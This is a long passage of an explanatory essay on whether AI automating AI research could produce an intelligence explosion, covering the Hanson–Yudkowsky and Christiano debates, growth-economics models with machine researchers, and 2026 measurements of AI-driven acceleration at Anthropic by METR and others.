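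Hanson also used history against Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky had said that progress speeds up most when something changes the process that makes the improvements, as sex changed natural selection and science changed human thought. Hanson inferred from this that the arrival of human culture should have brought a much larger jump than farming or industry. In his data, the three jumps are about the same size. He also did not think that writing could have caused farming, since few early farmers could write.

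Yudkowsky answered that he was not trying to explain the size of populations or economies. For example, a new kind of wolf might use 10 percent more energy and hunt 20 percent better. If the supply of rabbits is fixed, the better wolves replace the old ones and there are fewer wolves in total. Growth in numbers can therefore be a bad measure of improvement in design. This is true, but if economic history cannot count against Yudkowsky's theory, it cannot support the theory either, and he had no other long record to test it on.

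His own reference class was even smaller. He compared the arrival of self-improving AI only with the origin of life, and only to suggest how large the event might be. Hanson later described him as using two cases, the origin of life and the origin of human minds, and asked why anyone should accept that choice. Neither man had a rule for choosing cases that the other had to accept. The choice also affects Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence, because growth hundreds of times faster looks extraordinary next to the twentieth century but is roughly what happened at each transition in Hanson's series.

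Others doubt that history divides into modes. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. On this reading, growth sped up more or less continuously, and the Industrial Revolution was part of a long acceleration instead of a break with the past. Hanson had tried a continuous curve of this kind, but its average error was 10 percent, much worse than that of his modes, and his best fit reached infinite output in 2004.

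The data may be too poor to decide between the two readings. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had built a statistical model of the same history. The commenter points out that if a researcher says only that output equals some curve plus an error, every curve fits, because the error can account for whatever the curve gets wrong. A real test requires a theory of how large the errors should be and how one year's error affects the next, and the commenter had found such a theory very hard to state.

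The most recent part of the record does not clearly support either reading. Christiano's list continues with a doubling that took 20 years and another that was taking longer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century has fallen far behind the long-run trend. Open Philanthropy puts the latest doubling of world output at 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. In Hanson's preferred version, industry becomes dominant in 2020, when the economy should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years.

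A long acceleration can end for good. Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which world population reached infinity in 2026, whereas the United Nations has projected that it will level off at around 11 billion. But Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* points out that growth rates have risen greatly over history, and argues that 120 years of steady growth are not enough to rule out another rise. That seems right, though it doesn't show that another rise is likely. To judge how likely it is, a forecaster has to explain why the acceleration stopped. If it stopped because richer people no longer had more children, as Besiroglu's argument about population suggests, then machines that can be copied might restart it. The historical record therefore supports a forecast about AI only when combined with a theory about causes, which is what Yudkowsky had asked for.

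### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed their dispute in late 2021, in written conversations about a 2018 essay by Christiano. In it, Christiano defended what he called a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. This is slow only compared with Yudkowsky's scenario, since the world economy has never doubled in four years. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first. Before any AI could transform the world in a year, many companies would have built and sold weaker ones, which would already have sped up the economy.

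Christiano also had a new answer to the chimpanzee argument, which was that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. When selection began to favour abilities that happened to help with technology, our ancestors quickly made the easy gains. But AI companies work on useful abilities from the start, so they should not leave such a large gain to be found by accident. This weakens the analogy considerably, though a sudden jump is still possible because developers can only pursue the improvements they know how to look for.

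Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from having much effect on world output, so growth might look ordinary for years before a far more capable system suddenly arrived. If he was right, growth statistics would be a poor way to tell his view from Christiano's in advance. The two struggled to find a near-term question on which they clearly disagreed. The best they found was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which Yudkowsky thought at least twice as likely as Christiano did.

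## Growth theory when machines do the research

Hanson and Yudkowsky did not get a value for r, the exponent that determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, from evidence about brains or economic history. Economists have since looked for one by applying Jones's equation to research done by machines. In that equation, progress depends on the number of researchers (L), how much they duplicate each other's work (λ) and how quickly ideas get harder to find (β).

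### Researchers made of software

Suppose AI can do AI research as well as a person can. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research labour that one unit of computing power supplies, and let C be the computing power available for research. Then:

L = CA

A laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers if it buys twice as many chips, or if its software improves so much that each researcher needs only half as much computing power. Substituting CA for L in Jones's equation gives:

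dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Ord finds this substitution in recent economic models and traces it to Solomonoff and Moravec. If nobody adds chips, C is constant and the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is therefore explosive if λ is greater than β, that is, if λ/β is above one.

Doubling A has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It doubles the number of AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. It also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Progress speeds up if the first effect is larger, which happens when λ > β.

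The ratio λ/β is also the return to research, which economists can measure from human research alone. When the technology itself supplies the research effort, an explosion requires each doubling of effort to yield more than one doubling of the technology. Estimates from human researchers can therefore be used directly to test this condition, provided that machines get the same return.

Two cases show how much depends on this number. In both, λ is 0.6, so doubling the number of researchers raises their output of ideas by about half.

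| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research (λ/β) | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Growth of A if the number of human researchers grows by 4 percent a year | 6 percent | 3 percent |
| r when AI does the research | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Successive doublings of A, in years, if the first takes one year | 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 … | 1, 1.15, 1.32, 1.52 … |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 20 years |
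| Long run | infinite after 7.7 years | growth rate keeps falling |

An economist who studied only human researchers would find nothing unusual in one technology improving twice as fast as another. Once software does the research, the same factor of two means that progress explodes in the faster technology and gradually slows in the other. The two paths are hard to tell apart at first, since three doublings take 2.6 years on the explosive path and 3.5 years on the slowing one.

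Ord points out that this is strictly a model of a labour explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous without becoming cleverer. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on raising their own intelligence.

### Choosing the human record

The result depends heavily on which technology is used to estimate β. In the 2020 study of research productivity by Bloom, Jones and others, the number of chip researchers grew by roughly 7 percent a year and the density of transistors by about 35 percent. If λ is one, Jones's β is 0.2 for chips and the return to research is 5. For the American economy, β is about 3 and the return is one third.

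With λ at one and CA substituted for L, these figures give r values of 1.8 for chips and −1 for the economy. If the first doubling of A took a year in each case, A would become infinite after about 2.3 years using the value for chips. Using the value for the economy, the next three doublings would take 4, 16 and 64 years.

Neither figure is right for AI software. The substitution works only if doubling A doubles research labour, and doubling the productivity of the American economy would not double the number of AI researchers a chip can run. The relevant measure is the computing power AI software needs to reach a fixed level of performance. This measure also avoids the problem that intelligence has no obvious unit, because a program that needs half the computing power for the same result is twice as efficient however intelligence is measured.

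Several researchers have estimated returns of this kind, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, collects their results:

| Type of software | Source of the estimate | Return to research | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
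| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

These estimates come almost entirely from the work of human programmers, and they are much closer to one than the figures for chips or the whole economy. Only the range for language models excludes a return below one, and only narrowly. From human evidence alone, we could conclude that an explosion in AI software is possible, but not whether it will happen.

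### A vetted equation that can explode

In 2008 Hanson wanted people to reason about AI using concepts that economists had vetted. Jones's equation is a good candidate, because it replaced models that the data contradicted and economists have fitted it to many industries. But the equation allows explosive growth once software supplies the labour, if λ and β take values that the human record does not rule out.

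Hanson could not have dismissed a model merely because it contained an explosion, since the standard model contains one too. But recursion alone is not enough to produce an explosion in the equation. With β at 0.8, AI does all the research and improves itself without end, yet its progress still slows down. Even after the equation has been vetted, whether an explosion occurs depends on the parameters, and people can argue about those with evidence.

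Growth economists also disagree about the equation itself. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, argues that the 2020 study did not settle which theory of growth is right. The study showed that it took more and more researchers to keep improving individual products. But Aghion and others have replied that this fits a rival theory, in which the number of product lines grows with the population and entrepreneurs replace a product once it becomes too hard to improve. On that theory, how hard it is to improve one product is a poor guide to how hard it is to find ideas in general.

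The post's author worries that people in the effective altruism movement rely too much on Jones's approach, partly because Jones happens to share their interest in AI and the long-term future. Yudkowsky had raised the same problem, that several theories can fit one history. Because of this problem, estimates of λ/β carry some uncertainty about the model as well as uncertainty in the data.

### Weak links

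The calculations so far assume that AI does every part of the research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, first circulated in 2017, Aghion, Jones and Jones explain why growth may be much slower if people still have to do some of it. They start from the economist William Baumol's 1967 observation that industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while industries that improve slowly take up more of it. Growth then depends mostly on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve".

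A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose research has two parts, writing code, which AI does, and choosing what to test, which people do. Let X be the amount of the first and H the amount of the second. If the two are poor substitutes for each other, research output might be:

R = 1 / (1/X + 1/H)

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. Here σ is one half, and any value below one makes both inputs essential. If X and H are both 2, output is 1. Raising X tenfold lifts output to 1.8, and raising it a thousandfold lifts output to just under 2. Even an infinite amount of code would only double output, because people would still choose tests at the same pace.

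The same effect can stop an explosion. When X equals H, one percent more AI labour raises research output by only half a percent, so the equation behaves as if λ were half as large. When X is ten times H, the gain is less than a tenth of a percent. In the explosive case from before, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, progress now speeds up only while X is less than half of H. After that, each improvement in efficiency adds too little to research to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so the growth rate starts to fall while AI still supplies less labour than people.

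AI could escape this limit by taking over the human part as well, but partial automation may not be enough. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, so the share left to people approaches zero. The economy grows at a steady rate instead of exploding, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the tasks that only they can do remain essential and expensive while everything else becomes cheap. Essential human tasks in research can prevent explosive growth in ideas in the same way.

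The paper did not present this result as a forecast. It noted that the result depends on whether automation spreads faster or slower than the prices of machine-made goods fall, and that economists did not yet know enough to choose the right assumptions. The bottleneck therefore depends on the choice of parameters as much as the explosion does.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) applies the argument to AI that can do anything a person can. He considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth, which has stayed at about 2 percent a year in the United States for 150 years. But he expects weak links to delay the gains until machines have taken over the vast majority of them. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but people have not become 100 million times as productive.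 One weak link is that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

This is good evidence that huge gains in one input can have small effects on the whole, but weaker evidence about AI that can also choose the matrix. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI's abilities have grown very fast and will continue to, but still expects AI to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term. His argument concerns the whole economy, where the weak links include construction, care and other work that has little to do with writing AI software. An intelligence explosion could in principle begin inside AI laboratories while the rest of the economy grew at its usual pace.

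### The same history with two outcomes

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to measure how important automation has been in American history and then project the process into the future. In their model, each task is done by people or machines, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to a machine when the two cost the same, so switching brings no immediate gain. The gain comes later, as machines improve faster than people. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's.

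They also ask what would have happened if automation had stopped in 1950 while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates. About 87 percent of private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The tasks that people still had to do would have limited the gains from better machines at the tasks already automated.

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a loop in which automation produces more ideas, which allow more automation. Growth speeds up for at least fifty years in both of their main scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern of the private sector, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, after the last weak links are gone.

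Both scenarios use the same theory and data from the same country. They differ in which industry's past they use as the guide to AI, so choosing between their parameters raises the old argument about reference classes again. One weakness in the historical measurements is that no official record shows which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

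### Loops that strengthen each other

The equation with L = CA contains a single technology. AI researchers could improve software, design better chips and work on the machines that make chips, and progress in each field would help the others. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this network of fields.

When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, two linked fields can both speed up even though each would slow down on its own. Suppose software and chip design both have these values, and that better software and better chips each increase the amount of AI labour in proportion. If only software doubles in quality, labour doubles. The extra labour multiplies software's growth rate by 1.52, but the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 1.74, so progress slows. If software and chips both double in quality, labour quadruples.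 The extra labour then multiplies each field's growth rate by 2.3, which more than offsets the division by 1.74, so both fields speed up.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, output becomes infinite within six years when AI takes over all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks do not change this result as long as automation spreads fast enough.

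This greatly weakens any argument based on a single technology. Showing that software research has a return of 0.75 does not show that AI progress as a whole will slow down. But the calculation treats a loop through chip design the same way as a loop through software, even though new software can start working within hours and a new kind of chip may need a new factory. The six-year figure therefore depends on the assumption that the slower loops keep up.

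The economic loop may be more dependable than the loop in which machines improve their own intelligence. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the research on AI that can do essentially all work, find that automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could then build more machines. They find that automated research would speed up this change but might not bring it about on its own. Yudkowsky had instead emphasised a mind that improves its own design before it has much effect on the economy. Growth theory supports the economic loop more firmly, but that loop can run no faster than factories can build machines.

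### Infinity and the length of a turn

The date at which a model's output becomes infinite attracts attention, but Ord argues that it owes a lot to the form of the equation. If dA/dt equals kA^r, growth that is faster than exponential always becomes infinite at some date, even when r is only 1.001. Other equations behave differently. One of them is:

dA/dt = kA log A

The growth rate is now k log A, which rises without limit as A rises. A grows faster than any exponential but is finite at every date. It takes as long to go from 100 to 10,000 as it took to go from 10 to 100, and as long again to reach 100 million. This equation could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

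Only a narrow range of equations gives growth between exponential growth and growth to infinity in finite time, but Ord thinks such growth is the normal case once a model includes the time each turn of the feedback loop takes. He calls this the generation time and proves that A becomes infinite by some date only if infinitely many turns fit in before that date and their gains add up without limit.

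The condition on time is much harder to meet. If each turn takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many turns fit into twice the length of the first. Turns of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit, so A never becomes infinite however much each turn adds. If the turns shrink fast enough, A becomes infinite even with a small fixed gain from each.

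Rising growth rates therefore do not show that a measure will soon become infinite. If an AI measure grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the month after and so on, it would grow ever faster but never become infinite.

Ord doubts that generation times can approach zero, because better chips and training runs take months to decades. An AI can take just seconds to rewrite the surrounding software that supplies its tools and instructions, but that software is only a small part of the system, and the gains from changing it alone would probably run out soon.

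A minimum generation time would greatly alter the explosive case with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4. In that case, the first five doublings of A take 1, 0.87, 0.76, 0.66 and 0.57 years, and the sixth takes half a year. The original equation makes A infinite after 7.7 years. If each generation doubles A and takes at least six months, A is only about 4,000 times its starting value by then, and it continues to double twice a year. Ord expects a roughly similar path, in which growth accelerates while AI replaces slow human work, settles at a fast exponential rate when generations cannot get shorter, and finally levels off.

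A 4,000-fold gain in under eight years would still be an intelligence explosion in the broad sense. Ord stresses that AI could be dangerous without any lasting acceleration, because research that ran ten times as fast would bring a decade of progress every year.

Ord's criticism matters more to anyone hoping to settle the question by measurement. Whether A becomes infinite depends on the whole future path, including how short the turns can get, so no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an infinite A without an assumption about the form of the equation. Ord would treat a measured r above one as some evidence for an explosion and a measured r below one as some evidence against it. He also suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training. Hanson had said growth economics should guide thinking about AI until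 people could observe substantial self-improvement, but Ord's result means that people will still need a theory to extrapolate from early observations.

### More researchers or better ones

Jones's equation combines all research labour into one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. L = CA has the same flaw, because a more efficient program supplies more copies of a researcher who may still be unable to do part of the job.

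Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much of that work it can do with a given amount of computing power. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

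Growth can explode in this model even though human tasks never disappear completely. Suppose σ is one half, as in the example with code and tests. When the share of human tasks halves, people can spend twice as long on each remaining task, and half as many tasks delay the rest. The maximum research output with unlimited AI labour therefore quadruples. In the steady-growth example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over tasks at a fixed rate, whereas here better AI takes them over faster. The disagreement about weak links is then about how quickly the human share shrinks as AI improves.

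Each kind of improvement has its own return to research, and both returns have to be above one. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines four estimates, which together imply growth of about 2.5-fold a year. One comes from the falling price of running AI models at a fixed score on a science test, and three come from studies of how models are trained. The number of research staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first growth factor by the logarithm of the second gives a return of 1.07.

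Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46 percent of that growth to better software rather than more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. These figures give a return of 3.45.

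Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible range of each input:

| Outcome | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above one, so an explosion occurs | 49 percent |
| Only the capability return above one | 37 percent |
| Only the efficiency return above one | 7 percent |
| Neither return above one | 7 percent |

Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent depends on the ranges he chose, so it is not the probability of an explosion. His finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, since efficiency has the lower return in 80 percent of the combinations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together. Existing estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten.

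The high return for capability is somewhat doubtful because the estimate depends on the assumptions that 96 test tasks fairly represent the work of AI research and that a task's length determines how hard it is for a machine. Choosing a research direction, however, may be a short task that is hard for AI. Ord warns that an AI's time horizon could become infinite if it merely became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if it still lacked creativity or could not learn from few examples.

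Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that laboratories use for experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. This omission could make the model overstate how much AI speeds up research. But the model also understates the benefit of AI that chooses research directions better than any person, because it counts this only as a gain in efficiency.

The return of 1.07 also depends on a count of human staff. Tadepalli assumes that AI did only a small share of the research in the years he studied, so he uses the growth of the workforce to measure the growth of research effort. If AI was already doing a growing share, effort grew faster than the workforce and the true return was lower. If the growth rate of effort was 7 percent higher than he estimated, the true return was one.

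## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

Tadepalli's return of 1.07 comes from years in which people did nearly all the research. By 2026 AI was writing much of the code at leading laboratories, so researchers could start to measure its contribution instead of inferring it from brains or economic history. These measurements are the first data from outside human-only experience. But nobody has yet used them alone to estimate the strength of the feedback loop, and the main estimates still use at least one number from research done by people.

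### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration as a product of three elasticities:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a laboratory can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Research effort combines human researchers, AI that does research, and the computing power used for experiments.

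They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale based on scores from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one unit higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist who doubts that an explosion is near, cites a rule of thumb that a gain of five units roughly doubles the task length measured by METR's time horizon.

Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that efficiency triples every year. The staff of leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have each grown at about the same rate, so they assume that research effort has too. They therefore put the return to research, the ratio of the two growth rates, at one.

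To estimate how capability responds to efficiency, they assume that doubling efficiency raises capability as much as doubling the computing power used for training. They can then compare models' ECI scores with their training computing power. Scores rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of computing power, so tripling either computing power or efficiency adds about seven points.

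They have almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they work out how large the response would have to be:

1 × response × 6.5 > 1, so response > 0.15

One more ECI unit must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. If algorithms become 1 percent more efficient, capability rises by 0.065 ECI units. If each unit adds 15 percent to research effort, effort then rises by about 1 percent. With a return of one, that is just enough to offset the greater difficulty of finding the next idea.

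For comparison, they estimate the actual response. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 units higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its coding tool Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9 percent per unit, compounded. Productivity would have had to rise at least ninefold to reach the threshold.

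By this estimate, the loop had about 60 percent of the strength it needed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to have risen with each generation of models, and they don't rule out the loop crossing that threshold soon.

### The weakest inputs

Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely, and the threshold is very sensitive to them. If we keep the other values and change only this one, we get:

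| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Threshold per ECI unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.37 | 42 percent |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining of the largest models | 0.83 | 18 percent |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1 | 15 percent |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.14 | 13 percent |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 | 7 percent |

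With the tenfold estimate, 9 percent is above the threshold and the conclusion reverses. Outsiders can't easily choose between these figures, because laboratories have published little since 2024 about how much computing power they used to train their models. Without that information, they can't tell how much of a model's improvement came from better algorithms.

Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody has published how much of research spending goes to such work, but if it made up 5 percent and grew at that pace, total effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year, and the threshold would rise to 21 percent.

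Cunningham and colleagues regard the slope of 6.5 as their best-measured number, but it depends on algorithmic improvements working equally well at every scale. They cite research by Hans Gundlach and others which found that improvements have mostly helped large models. In an extreme version, a new algorithm does nothing until a laboratory has enough computing power to exploit it, so better algorithms would soon stop raising capability if the supply of chips stopped growing. But laboratories may have found algorithms of this kind because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply, they would have had a reason to look for other kinds.

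The 9 percent is probably too high as an average for the period, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because labour is only one part of research effort. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. By that formula, a fourfold gain in labour makes research only 2.1 times as fast, or about 5 percent per unit. The loop would then fall short even with the tenfold estimate in the table.

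An average can also hide a recent change. If nearly all of the effect on researchers came from the last six units and hardly any from the first ten, the latest unit could be above 15 percent while the average stayed at 9 percent. The question is about the latest unit, and there is no published figure for that unit alone.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the missing elasticity without surveys. If a laboratory divides its money well between staff, experiments and AI workers, an extra dollar adds equally to research in each use. The share of spending that goes to AI workers then equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the number of AI workers rises by one percent. The response to capability is that share multiplied by γ (gamma), which measures how much one more ECI unit is worth compared with running more copies of the old model. Older estimates of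 γ range from 0.15 to 0.3.

The threshold looks distant on these figures. With γ at 0.3, laboratories would have to spend half their research budgets on running AI researchers for the response to reach 15 percent, and with γ at 0.15 even the whole budget would fall just short. If they spend a tenth, the response is between 1.5 and 3 percent, far below the 9 percent from the survey. However, the method may understate the response when AI improves so quickly that budgets lag behind its usefulness. The estimates of γ also come from older models and from two studies that used different tasks.

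### From code to research

Much depends on how far AI raises researchers' productivity, so it matters how that gain is measured. Anthropic reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the true gain, since it counts lines of code and not their quality.

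Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much extra research the extra code represents. Suppose researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time coding (this β has nothing to do with the one in Jones's equation), and AI multiplies their code by M but does not help with anything else. In the simplest model, their total output rises by a factor of:

U = M^β

If β is one half and M is 8, U is 2.83.

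U stays between roughly 2.75 and 3.1 however well code can replace other work, which is surprising given the problems that weak links cause elsewhere. If code is a poor substitute for thinking and experiments, researchers who get a fast coding tool will spend more of their time on that other work. Producing eight times as much code would then require coding to be at least 20 times as fast, which would free a great deal of time. If code is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time coding, and producing eight times as much code requires each hour to be only about four times as productive.

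The same reasoning is evidence against the most severe kind of bottleneck. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, and AI did not speed up that other work, researchers could at most have doubled their code by giving half their time to it. They produced far more than that, so Kwa infers that the elasticity of substitution is at least one half. This inference holds only if the extra code is worth having. Kwa has seen colleagues use AI to write many programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as one that diagrams all the tasks in a project. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Correcting for a plausible amount of padding lowers U to about two.

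Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, counting only AI's help with code. He says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Even the higher figure of 2.83 would make research as a whole only 1.77 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula, because experiments still need computing power. This is consistent with what Anthropic said in April 2026, that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace.

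Survey estimates vary widely. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by three. The difference would make sense if AI mostly speeds up tasks that matter less. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions.

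Randomised trials should be more reliable. In an early-2025 trial, METR (2026) randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI, and experienced developers took 19 percent longer with it. They believed it had made them about 20 percent faster, so self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect. In a later trial, some of the same developers were 18 percent faster with AI, though the uncertainty range included a small slowdown. Newly recruited developers were 4 percent faster. But this trial was becoming unreliable because developers avoided it, or kept certain tasks out of it, when they did not want to work without AI. It therefore missed the cases where AI probably helped most.

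### A faster year at Anthropic

METR also tried starting from the models' results in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's internal data to investigate whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. According to the commentator thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the evidence available to the investigators included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used for training, counts of code and about 15 interviews with staff.

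Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and stressed how uncertain that estimate was.

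METR was confident that the computing power used for training had not started growing faster, but much less certain that AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra speed. If it does, AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's calculation from code implies a similar figure, 1.77, although his is for the second quarter and METR's is for October.

The agreement is less reassuring given what a doubling implies about algorithms. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a test score depends on the product of training computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Computing power has been growing four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. If scores rise 1.9 times as fast while computing power grows only as fast as before, efficiency would have to grow about thirtyfold a year to account for the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that is more than three times the old growth rate. Research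 that goes 1.7 times as fast would not normally speed up efficiency growth that much.

Something else probably contributed, then, or the scores exaggerate the improvement. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. It also warned that growth before then might have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. One possible reason for the difference is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the ECI, found that on three of four measures these models improve two to three times as fast as earlier kinds. They appeared in late 2024, partway through METR's comparison period, so the slower progress before them lowers the baseline. Because people developed reasoning models, an acceleration that came from them would not be evidence of a loop.

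Outsiders can't check which explanation is right. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement therefore deserves more weight than a company's statement about itself, but less than a study that other researchers can repeat.

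The staff polls are the weakest evidence. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. This would be well above the ninefold gain in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, but the newer model is also more capable than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more units. A doubling between two models meets the 15 percent threshold only if they are less than about 4.5 units apart. METR called the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much.

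Under the policy that sets out Anthropic's safety commitments, acceleration is dramatic if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the change is plausibly due to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already reached this threshold.

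That would still not make the acceleration self-sustaining. Better tools could double the pace of research once without increasing it further, and Anthropic was also adding staff and chips during this period. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Researchers can't tell from a single doubling whether another will follow. They would need to know whether each new model shortens the time to the next by more than the previous one did.

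### Why the estimates of the loop disagree

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is more favourable to an explosion than Cunningham and colleagues' calculation. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared the pace of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers working on it. They found that software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which would put the return to research above one.

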